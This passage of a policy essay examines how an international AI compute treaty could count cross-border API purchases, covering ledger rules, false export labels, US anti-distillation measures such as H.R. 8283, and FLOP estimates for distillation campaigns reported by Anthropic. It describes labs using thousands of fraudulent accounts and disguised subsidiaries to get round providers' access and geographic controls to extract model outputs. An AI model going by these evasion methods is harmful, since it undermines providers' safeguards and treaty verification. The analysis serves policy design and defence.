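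Researchers can't follow each shirt or steel beam, so they use averages. They combine tables of what each industry in each country buys from every other industry with each industry's emissions per dollar of sales. If a country's steelmakers emit 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar and a foreign car maker buys $1 million of steel, the researchers count 2,000 tonnes toward the country where people buy the cars instead of the steelmakers' country. They then do the same for the coal and ore that the steelmakers bought, and for their suppliers' purchases. Aguirre's graph traces a supply chain backwards in much the same way.

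Peters, Minx, Weber and colleagues (2011) calculated in *Growth in Emission Transfers via International Trade from 1990 to 2008* that producing traded goods and services released 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2008, or 26% of the world total. They also found that the net transfer of emissions from developing to developed countries had grown since 1990 by more than the developed countries had cut under the Kyoto Protocol. Those countries could meet their targets at home while their imports caused more emissions elsewhere. Country A's purchases from C follow the same pattern.

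The comparison is weaker if country C has its own compute limit. Developing countries had no Kyoto targets, so emissions that moved there were no longer capped, but work that A sends to C would still count toward C's limit.

Governments have mostly used consumption accounts as statistics. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both set national targets for emissions on a country's own territory, partly because governments can control those directly. The EU's carbon border levy comes closest to a real charge. European importers must pay for the emissions released in making goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser imported since January 2026, and standard values apply if the maker's own figures are missing. The levy does not reduce the exporting country's inventory, so China still reports the emissions from steel it sells to Germany, even though a German importer has paid for them.

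Charging compute to the customer's state would in some ways be easier than charging carbon emissions to the state that consumes the goods. A car contains the work of thousands of suppliers, whereas an API call has one seller, who knows how many tokens it sold and which model generated them. The reason for charging the customer's state is also stronger for compute, because carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever is responsible for it, whereas for D, it matters which country's labs benefit from the compute.

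### A ledger for two states

Suppose again that chips in A run for 40 million chip-hours a year and chips in C for 100 million, and that each country is at its limit. Customers in A buy 10 million of C's chip-hours through APIs, 4 million for development and 6 million for ordinary use. (These numbers are illustrative, and real purchases may be far smaller.) The table shows what happens if the sale counts only toward the host's total, if the customer's state adds it and the host deducts it, and if the customer's state adds it but the host does not deduct it.

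| Rule (millions of chip-hours) | Country A, limit 40 | Country C, limit 100 | Sum of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host pays | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Customer pays, all API use | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Customer pays, development use only | 44 | 96 | 140 |
| Both pay, all API use | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Both pay, development use only | 44 | 100 | 144 |

The chips run for 140 million chip-hours in every row. If API use counts toward the host's total, both countries are within their limits and D's complaint remains. If all API use counts toward the customer's total, A is 10 million over its limit and must buy less or switch off some of its own chips, while C can run another 10 million. After both adjust, A might run 30 million at home and buy 10 million, while C runs 110 million and sells 10 million. The world total is still 140 million, but A's customers now have 40 million in total, wherever the chips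 are, as D was promised.

If the compute counts toward both countries' totals, A has to make the same cut but C gains no room, so the world total falls to 130 million. Each chip-hour sold abroad uses up two chip-hours of allowance, one in each country. For ordinary use, this heavily penalizes trade, and it would fall hardest on countries with few chips of their own. For development use, the penalty discourages the trade that worries D, and A's overshoot is only 4 million.

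### If only one country adjusts its books

Customer accounting depends on two governments recording the same sale. If A misses a purchase that C has subtracted, the compute disappears from the accounts, as 4 million chip-hours did in the earlier example. If A adds its 10 million chip-hours but C doesn't subtract them, the accounts sum to 150 million because they count the same work twice.

For a treaty meant to restrain AI, missing compute is much worse than compute counted twice. The treaty can prevent missing compute by letting C subtract only those sales that A has already entered in its own account. The Paris Agreement has a similar rule for trade in emission cuts. A country that sells a cut to another must add the tonnes back to its own balance, so that both cannot claim the same cut. If A doesn't record a sale, the compute stays on C's account. C then has a reason to press A to record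 it, and C's providers have a reason to avoid customers whose governments won't record sales.

Double counting is also less of a problem than it sounds. In corporate carbon reporting, a power company reports the emissions from its chimneys, and a factory that buys the electricity reports the same emissions under a separate heading. Readers know not to add the two. A compute treaty could take the world total from the meters on the chips and use the national accounts only to compare states with their limits. Readers would then not mistake the sum of 144 million in the last row of the table for the world total.

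### If the host calls its own work an export

A host that can subtract exports from its account has an obvious incentive to overstate them. Suppose both countries have adjusted, so that C runs 110 million chip-hours, sells 10 million of them and shows 100 million on its account. If C falsely labels another 10 million of its own labs' work as sales to A, its account drops to 90 million and it can run 10 million more, for a total of 120 million. If A records only the real sales, the two accounts still add up to 140 million chip-hours, but the two countries' chips run 150 million.

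Requiring A's confirmation stops C from reporting fake sales to A, because A has its own limit and won't accept a charge for work its customers never bought. Under the American headquarters test, compute that a lab in C buys from itself through a subsidiary in A stays on C's account. The treaty could also refuse any deduction for sales to non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did for exports of CFCs.

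A willing accomplice is harder to deal with. Suppose country E has a limit of 20 million chip-hours, uses only 5 million, and agrees to confirm 15 million of invented purchases in return for a favour. E stays within its limit, C gains room for 15 million, and the two have secretly traded part of a quota. The members might allow such trades openly, but then the limits D had negotiated would again not be the ones that applied.

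The more reliable remedy is the "both pay" rule, which gives the host no deduction. C's account then equals what its chips perform, which inspectors can measure, and C gains nothing by relabelling. But without a deduction, C also loses its incentive to report its exports. Neither government gains from revealing a sale, because A would rather not be charged and C would rather not lose a customer. The treaty would have to require providers to report their foreign development customers and penalise those that didn't.

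On balance, charging both states for development use alone seems to be the strongest form of the customer charge. It addresses D's complaint, leaves out hospitals and insurers, and removes the benefit of a false export label. But it depends more than the other rules on knowing who the customers are and what they do with the answers.

### Open-weight models and public data

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on whatever chips are available, so a lab in A doesn't need C's best-known AI company to write its solutions. Charging API calls to the customer's state might therefore seem to simply drive labs to these models.

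If the lab runs the model on chips in A, the charge has worked as intended. The chip-hours appear on A's account like any others, so the lab gains nothing by avoiding the API, provided that its model needs about as much compute as the one behind the API. If the lab rents chips in C, the treaty can charge A for the rental on the same principle as for an API call.

Charging becomes difficult when the lab buys answers from a small company that runs an open-weight model in a country outside the treaty, because no member's inspectors can visit the chips. A's government would have to work from the training data instead. MIRI's draft would already let inspectors see this data for runs above 10²² FLOP. A rule could treat any synthetic data they find as imported and charge a standard amount of compute per token, unless the lab shows that it generated the data on chips whose compute is already counted.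 The charge would often be wrong for a particular dataset, and it would miss smaller runs, but hiding the supplier would no longer reduce the charge to zero.

Public data is the larger gap. Suppose a company in C uses 10 million chip-hours to write solutions and posts them online for free. Both the Commission and Casper and colleagues would let a lab in A train on them without counting any of that compute. The exemption makes sense as a matter of fairness between states, because labs in D can download the same solutions. It is more troubling if the treaty is also meant to slow AI development everywhere, because a single publication can help every lab in the world.

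It also invites abuse, because a lab could pay the company in C to publish exactly the data it wants. Casper and colleagues describe a related trick, in which a developer releases part of its own work just before a project starts so that the compute no longer counts. They suggest regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in, say, the six months before development began. A treaty could extend this to data that any lab in a state had paid for or requested. But inspectors would have to find the payment, and a company that publishes useful data as a favour may not leave one. The lab in A would then get its data without the compute counting toward A's total, though D would get the data too.

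## The case for controlling the transfer of capability instead of counting compute

Country D accepted its limit because it worried about what A's labs might build, and chip-hours measure that only indirectly. On a third view, the treaty should stop trying to decide which country's total includes the compute used to produce the answers a lab buys. A's lab gains some of the foreign model's ability by buying its answers, so the treaty should instead set rules on who may buy them and what buyers may do with them.

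### How compute misjudges a purchase

Some useful API purchases take hardly any compute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

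A national compute total measured in millions of chip-hours would round 5,000 answers to zero. A bank that used the same API to serve its customers all year would add a noticeable amount to that total, even though it would gain nothing that helps it build a model.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction for developers short of chips is to make one expensive query do repeated work.

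The compute behind a given answer also falls over time. If it fell 73-fold a year, like the testing costs that Ruiloba Portilla measured, solutions that took 10 million chip-hours to write this year would take about 137,000 next year and teach a student model just as much. (Costs also fall because chips get cheaper and providers cut their margins, so the real drop in compute is probably smaller.)

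The case for controlling the transfer of capability is strongest for governments that already restrict chip exports. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips to preserve its lead in computing power. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of high-end AI compute at about 74% and the Chinese share at 14%. A Chinese lab that trains on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, benefits from chips it could not legally import. The article argues that distillation undercuts the export controls "at the software layer", and FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, calls it a loophole in them.

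An access rule also takes effect earlier than a compute account, which records a purchase after the lab has stored the answers and the provider can't take them back. Under an access rule, the provider can refuse the lab before the sale, without working out how many FLOP the answers would have taken.

### What the providers' contracts prohibit

Providers already restrict access by contract. OpenAI's terms bar customers, with some exceptions, from using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's bar them from training competing systems without permission, as AsiaOne reports. Neither company offers its services in mainland China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it does not serve. A Beijing lab therefore can't buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. The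 American headquarters test for chips works in much the same way.

These terms suit the companies better than they would suit a treaty. A ban on training "competing" models applies to a start-up in California as much as to a lab in Beijing, and the provider can waive it for any customer. If a customer breaks the terms, the provider can close the account or sue, but neither would do much to deter a foreign lab that used a false name. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours in the campaigns that Anthropic reported.

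### What Washington has added

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, on what it calls adversarial distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to share information with American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum states policy but does not prohibit or penalize distillation.

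Later steps have been similar. In a June memorandum, the president told senior defence and intelligence officials to work with companies to prevent the theft or copying of advanced models, according to Government Executive (2026). *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned of Chinese distillation in September. The Commerce Department could go further by putting a lab on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. It had not done so over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

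Congress has a more specific proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
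- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- violate terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Training that the owner has authorised or that complies with the owner's terms is exempt. The definition has no compute threshold.

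The bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign companies that sell them fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of attackers, an interagency committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. The main targets are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or Russia. But the definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so a French lab that trained on the answers of an American company's model, in violation of the company's terms, could end up on the list. The bill would not require providers to check anything, and they could choose whether to share information with the government.

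The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, Just Security reports. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that it would cost $35 million through 2031. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. If it isn't law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

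Three other proposals deal with distillation less directly:

- The AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that the agency would have to separate such attacks from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop.
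- The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* announced, would help companies share information about attacks. They share little now, Just Security explains, partly because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Defense Department from buying or using certain Chinese models. According to Zhou, it would also cover "derivative models", including those that a developer made by distilling a restricted one.

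Section 1651 regulates a model based on which models it was derived from. New York's legislature took a similar approach in the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, as passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of compute, as well as any model distilled from one of these with more than $5 million of compute. The spending threshold for distilled models was therefore one-twentieth as high. Lawmakers amended the act in 2026, so the clause is more useful as an example for treaty drafters than as a guide to New York law.

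### China's answer in Chengdu

American Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026 that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting in cases that did amount to such theft, but made no concrete commitments.

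They were right about the technique, which AI labs everywhere use. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not instruct companies to distill American models.

The offer to act against theft may cover less than it seems to, because a lab that buys answers and trains on them may not be taking anyone's intellectual property. OpenAI's terms give the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in the output. Just Security, which favours sanctions, says that whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets is a novel question. A customer who trains on answers against the seller's terms has broken a contract, which isn't normally theft.

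The use of a false identity is easier to condemn than distillation itself. The same article suggests that a charge of unauthorised access under American computer-crime law may fit the conduct better than a charge of stealing trade secrets. An agreement against fraudulent accounts therefore looks more attainable than one against distillation, and China may come to want such an agreement for its own protection. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Chinese providers would have the same trouble with disguised customers.

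### Punishing the fraud or limiting the sale

The most common objection to an access rule is that distillation is legal and nobody can stop it. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that a ban would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He recommends that the United States sanction labs for industrial-scale fraud without restricting distillation itself.

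H.R. 8283, as introduced, goes further because it covers customers who break a provider's terms even if they use their real names. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The main complaint, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), is that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and can change at any time. Critics would prefer the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

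That would make the law fairer but less useful to D. If a lab in A buys 10 million chip-hours' worth of solutions under its own name from a willing seller in C, nobody has committed fraud, but the lab has learned just as much as it would have through fraud. A rule against fraud protects the seller, but to reassure D, a treaty would also have to restrict honest sales, which none of the American measures does.

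Access rules also don't cover open-weight models, which a lab can download without going through a provider. H.R. 8283 protects only closed-source models with American owners. As open-weight models improve, a lab loses less when a provider turns it away.

### Accusers with a commercial interest

Much of the detailed evidence comes from companies that compete with the labs they accuse. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, drawing on Bloomberg, presents H.R. 8283 as a response to worries at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Chinese copies could undercut them on price and take their customers. Johnson notes that American AI companies also face lawsuits from news organisations and artists who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment.

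A commercial motive doesn't make an accusation false, and the White House and the three security agencies have since made the same one. Outsiders still can't check much of it. Just Security concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab's work. The yearly reports to Congress that H.R. 8283 requires would help, although the State Department could not put a company's confidential information on the public list without the company's permission.

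何 reports a proposal to publish a summary of the evidence for every accusation on the list. A treaty would need at least this, because governments are unlikely to accept restrictions on their own labs based only on claims by those labs' competitors.

### The cost to honest customers

Access controls also affect customers who have done nothing wrong. Zhou describes new measures against distillation that Anthropic announced in October 2026. The company reduces the API quotas of suspected distillers, closes accounts, and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing usable. It reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its detection system but acknowledges that the measures may disrupt legitimate users.

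If that rate applies to accounts, a provider with a million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. A university group that sends a model 50,000 mathematics problems to study the model's mistakes would be more likely to be flagged than a schoolteacher who asks for one solution, because the group's use looks very much like distillation.

Sanctions would extend the burden to cloud companies and firms that resell API access, which would have to screen their customers for links to listed labs. Just Security accepts that their complaints about this are legitimate, and recommends that agencies phase the measures in and license some transactions in advance.

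A licence could also help the university group. If a treaty or national law required one only for bulk purchases by organisations that train models, most customers would not need one, and researchers could apply before they started. The researchers would still have to wait for an answer and reveal their plans to a provider that might be a competitor.

Anthropic has asked other American providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, because otherwise distillers will move to less protected services. Likewise, a restriction in one host country does little if labs can buy comparable answers in another.

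### What a treaty partner could verify

For a treaty, the most serious objection is that the other members can't verify compliance with a unilateral access rule. D can count the chips in a data centre in C, but it can't see whether C's providers turned away A's labs. The providers hold that evidence, and may have lost money by refusing.

American policy also relies on discretion. H.R. 8283 says that the president "may" impose sanctions. The Just Security article supports this because a president who can delay or drop sanctions can use them to bargain. This discretion is a problem for D, because Washington could ease a restriction on A's labs in return for a trade concession, and D would have no right to object. The article also suggests that Chinese labs could avoid sanctions by giving "verifiable commitments" to stop, but does not explain how anyone would verify them.

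A treaty could make the rule mutual. Each member would require its providers to get a licence before any large sale to a foreign AI developer, keep sales records, and show them to inspectors. Inspectors could also open accounts in the name of an invented lab and try to buy access, to see whether the provider refuses. MIRI's draft already lists permitted training techniques and suggests barring non-members from model APIs, both of which the treaty would need.

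Test purchases would give weaker assurance than chip inspections. An inspector who finds a cluster switched off knows that nobody is training on it at that moment, but if a provider refuses a test purchase, the inspector learns only that it detected that particular disguise. D could learn more from complete sales records, but the requests in them may contain customers' trade secrets, and C's government would be unlikely to welcome foreign officials reading what its companies' customers ask.

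### Bought answers under a compute limit

If the treaty also limits compute, an access rule doesn't settle which country's total should include the compute used for the sales it allows. Suppose country C licenses its providers to sell country A's labs training data that takes 4 million chip-hours a year to generate. C's chips do the work, and the treaty has to count those chip-hours toward C's total, A's total or both. If the treaty doesn't specify, they count toward the country where the chips are located, as in MIRI's draft.

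If C refuses the licence, A's labs go without the data. That answers D's complaint, but C can use the 4 million chip-hours on its own models, so the world total stays the same. The refusal would not help a treaty meant to slow AI development everywhere unless the treaty also lowered C's limit.

An access rule also requires much the same information about customers and their purposes as a development-use charge. Either system could use the signs of purpose that H.R. 8283 lists, such as how concentrated the queries are and when they are made. A licence that named the model and the number of tokens would give C most of what it needs to estimate the compute, so a government that already ran a licensing system could keep a rough compute account with little extra work.

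The 5,000 answers from o1 would hardly change either country's compute total. An access rule could cover them unless it applied only to large sales, whether measured in tokens, dollars or chip-hours. H.R. 8283 sets no minimum, so officials would have to judge which small purchases matter.

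## How much compute the calls use

A provider can estimate the compute used for a sale with a simple calculation if it knows which model it sold and how many tokens it served. Outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, but even rough guesses show the size of the entry that countries A, C and D are arguing about.

### From tokens to operations

The usual approximation is:

**operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens**

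For each token, the chips perform two operations per parameter, or weight. They multiply the weight by a number that depends on the text so far and add the result to a running sum. Training takes six operations per weight because the program must also work out how to change each weight. Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few blocks of weights, and only the weights in those blocks are active. A model with 1 trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them for any one token. The token count includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applies the same rule of two operations per active parameter.

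The lab's 100,000 worked solutions of 2,000 tokens each total 2 × 10⁸ tokens. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, it uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so writing the solutions takes 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The student's training pass took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the chips abroad and the chips at home do about the same amount of work.

### Where the approximation goes wrong

The model's size is usually the largest unknown. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had roughly 200 billion total parameters, with a likely range of 100 to 400 billion, and that only some of them were active. Uncertainty about size alone can therefore make an outsider's estimate wrong by a factor of four.

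Long inputs take more compute than the formula gives, because the chips also compare each token with all the tokens before it. In a conventional model with 100 billion parameters and 80 layers, with about 10,000 numbers per token in each layer, processing a token takes about 3 million extra operations for every token before it. This adds about 4% to the compute for a 5,000-token exchange and about 80% for a 100,000-token one, though many newer designs reduce the extra compute. Estimated energy use also rises faster than input length. Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) quotes Epoch AI figures for GPT-4o of about 2.5 watt-hours for a 10,000-token input and about 40 watt-hours for a 100,000-token input, which is 16 times the energy for 10 times the text.

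Caching has the opposite effect. An AI agent that works in steps resends the whole history with every request. If a task takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the requests contain 2.55 million tokens in total, but only 100,000 of them are new. A provider that has stored its earlier calculations can skip most of the work on the repeated tokens. Applying the formula to all the tokens sent would overestimate the compute about 25-fold.

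Many models also generate pages of reasoning before they answer, and the customer may see only a summary or nothing at all. An inspector who estimated compute from the text in a lab's training data would miss the compute used to generate that hidden reasoning.

The provider can correct for nearly all of these errors from its own logs. They matter most if country A's government has to make the estimate, because it sees only what its labs received and paid for.

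### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, mostly for coding and the use of software tools, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and 150,000 to DeepSeek, some of which had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Anthropic gave no token counts, so any estimate of the compute has to assume them.

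If each exchange had 5,000 tokens and Claude had 100 billion active parameters, the three labs' 16.55 million exchanges contained about 83 billion tokens and took 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. If training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP, also an assumption, the exchanges took less than 0.02% as much compute as the training. On the first two assumptions, DeepSeek's exchanges took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than Heim and Koessler's single A100 could do in a week at full speed.

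Five thousand tokens per exchange is probably too few. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* That gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, or 3 to 8 × 10²² FLOP for the same assumed model. At 100,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for agents that read large amounts of code, the February total rises to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of 1% of the assumed training run.

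The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes these exchanges to five Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
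| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The exchanges add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. In February, Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. By July, DeepSeek was making 80 times as many in two weeks. Anthropic's count for Alibaba also rose quickly. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported Anthropic's earlier figure of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Most of the traffic therefore either came later or took Anthropic longer to find.

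If each exchange used 5,000 tokens, the newer campaigns would have used 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP on the same assumed model. At 100,000 tokens, they would have used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 4% of the assumed training run. The higher token count may fit Alibaba's exchanges better, because its prompts made Claude write out its reasoning and many of them concerned long, multi-step tasks.

All of these figures are small next to a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but MIRI's draft treaty sets much lower limits. The smallest estimate for the February campaigns is above the 10²² FLOP at which a training run would need approval. The smallest estimate for the later campaigns is nearly twice the draft's limit on post-training, and the largest is nearly four times its ceiling for any training run. None of these purchases would break the draft's rules, but they would be hard to treat as negligible under limits this low.

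### The same work in chips and days

The American threshold for remote access is another point of comparison. It is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. At full speed, each H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 760 of them would perform 6.5 × 10²² a day. Chips serving customers spend much of their time waiting for data, so a more realistic figure, assuming 30% of full speed, is 1.9 × 10²² operations a day.

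The cluster could process about 97 billion tokens a day with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. At that rate, it could have handled all the February exchanges in about 20 hours if each used 5,000 tokens, or in 17 days if each used 100,000. Training the assumed teacher on the same cluster would take 14 years.

Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1.6 million a day if they were spread over all 92 days from May to July. At 5,000 tokens each, they would have kept only about 64 H100s busy, but at 59,000 tokens each they would have filled the whole cluster. On the busiest day, when Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges, about 32,000 tokens each would have filled it. Whether Alibaba's use was above or below the American threshold (if the rule covers API calls at all) depends on the number of tokens per exchange, which only Anthropic and Alibaba know.

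The first February estimate converts to about 15,500 H100-hours, far below the 4 million that A's labs bought from C for development use in the earlier example. At 100,000 tokens per exchange, the later campaigns come to about 3.6 million H100-hours, so the example's 4 million is high but possible.

The chip-hour estimates depend heavily on the assumed 30% utilisation. A chip can process many tokens of a long prompt at once, which keeps it busy, but it writes each customer's answer one token at a time and spends much of that time fetching weights from memory, so utilisation can fall well below 30%. At 5%, the first February estimate would rise to 93,000 chip-hours, although the number of operations would not change. Long reasoning also means that fewer customers can share a chip, according to *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. A treaty that counts chip-hours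 would therefore give more weight to purchases of long answers than one that counts FLOP.

Energy use gives a rough check on these estimates. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 15,500 chip-hours spread over the February exchanges comes to about 1.3 watt-hours each. The same study estimates 0.31 watt-hours for the median query on a large, efficient service and more than ten times as much for long reasoning or agent queries, so the estimate is plausible. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 26 watt-hours per exchange, less than the 40 that Global Footprint Network quotes for GPT-4o.

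### Three bases for the charge

The estimates so far cover only inference. A treaty could also count some or all of the compute used to train the teacher model toward the customer's national total.

To count only part of the teacher's training compute, the treaty would divide it by the number of tokens the model serves over its lifetime. The result, the amortised training compute per token, would be added to the customer's national total for each token bought. If every token is counted this way, the amounts add up to the training compute actually used, so the same run isn't counted in full for each of ten states.

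The share depends on how a lab divides its compute between development and serving customers. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up less than 25% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, failed approaches and models that the companies never release. Labs rarely publish how their development compute compares with what they use to serve a particular model. If the two are equal over the model's lifetime, the customer's state would be charged at most another 0.25 FLOP for the final run for each FLOP of inference, or 1 FLOP if the treaty counts all research and development.

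A third way of counting adds all the compute used to train the teacher model to the compute used for inference, no matter how little the customer buys. Aguirre's compute causal graph leads to this result.

The table gives each charge in FLOP for an assumed model with 100 billion active parameters and a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It leaves out the extra compute needed for long inputs. The "final run" column uses Epoch AI's upper limit of 25%.

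| Campaigns and assumed tokens per exchange | Inference alone | Inference plus a share of the final run | Inference plus a share of all R&D | Inference plus the whole final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, 5,000 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| February, 100,000 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Later campaigns, 5,000 | 1.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
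| Later campaigns, 100,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

In the first row, counting the whole training run attributes about 6,000 times as much compute to the labs as counting inference does, because a provider trains a model once and spreads that compute over all the tokens the model serves. Under the table's assumptions, the teacher would serve 2 quadrillion tokens in its lifetime. The February campaigns bought about 0.004% of them, but counting the whole run treats the labs as if they had bought them all.

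On that basis, the charge also doesn't depend on how much a lab buys. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February would add as much to its state's total as MiniMax's 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the new model came from a separate training run, the switch would have added another 10²⁶ FLOP to the charge. One such run takes about 94 million chip-hours, more than twice country A's limit of 40 million. Few states would sign a treaty under which a handful of API calls could put them over their limit.

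Amortised shares are much more reasonable, but they depend on a forecast. Nobody knows how many tokens a model will serve until its provider retires it, and providers replace models often. If the teacher served only a tenth as many tokens as assumed, each token would carry ten times as much of the final run, and the first February charge would rise from 2.1 to 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. The host state has also already recorded the training, perhaps in an earlier year, so moving a share to the customer's state would mean revising old accounts. Including the share seems hardly worth the trouble, and inference alone is the most practical basis for a national account, because the share of the final run adds only about 25% on the main assumptions, while the number of tokens per exchange can change the result twentyfold.

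### What would make the purchases larger

A lab would need much more foreign compute if it used the teacher throughout the student's training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a foreign model could grade all of the student's attempts. If the student generated 20 trillion tokens of attempts and the teacher, again with 100 billion active parameters, processed them all, the teacher would use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 240 times the first February estimate and more than all the later campaigns combined, even if each exchange in those campaigns used 100,000 tokens.

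At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the grading would also cost $100 million. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest models for grading, partly because they can't afford to and partly because model graders are unreliable during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has seen labs use Claude for grading, but Lambert points out that the numbers were very small. The student model also has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning and runs on chips the lab owns or rents. Still, model prices have been falling fast, and a lab that pays with stolen cards, as Anthropic says some resellers do, may not care much about price.

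Labs also increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and one or more teachers score it token by token. This method too requires running the teacher throughout training. It normally needs the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which commercial APIs generally do not return in full. A lab is therefore more likely to use teachers whose weights it holds, on chips that a compute account already covers. If a provider began selling these scores in bulk, the scoring could move abroad.

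Ordinary synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. Lambert says the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours to make it, and relied on a public supercomputer and donated cloud credits because it did not have enough GPUs of its own. That is far more than the 15,500 H100-hours in the first February estimate, although the supercomputer's GPUs were slower than H100s. He describes buying from an API as a shortcut to more compute for any lab that can't get enough chips, and considers the February campaigns a small part of the synthetic data that American APIs produce. Anthropic's figures cover one provider and only the campaigns it detected, so the total number of answers bought through APIs must be larger, and it includes honest purchases that nobody has reason to announce.

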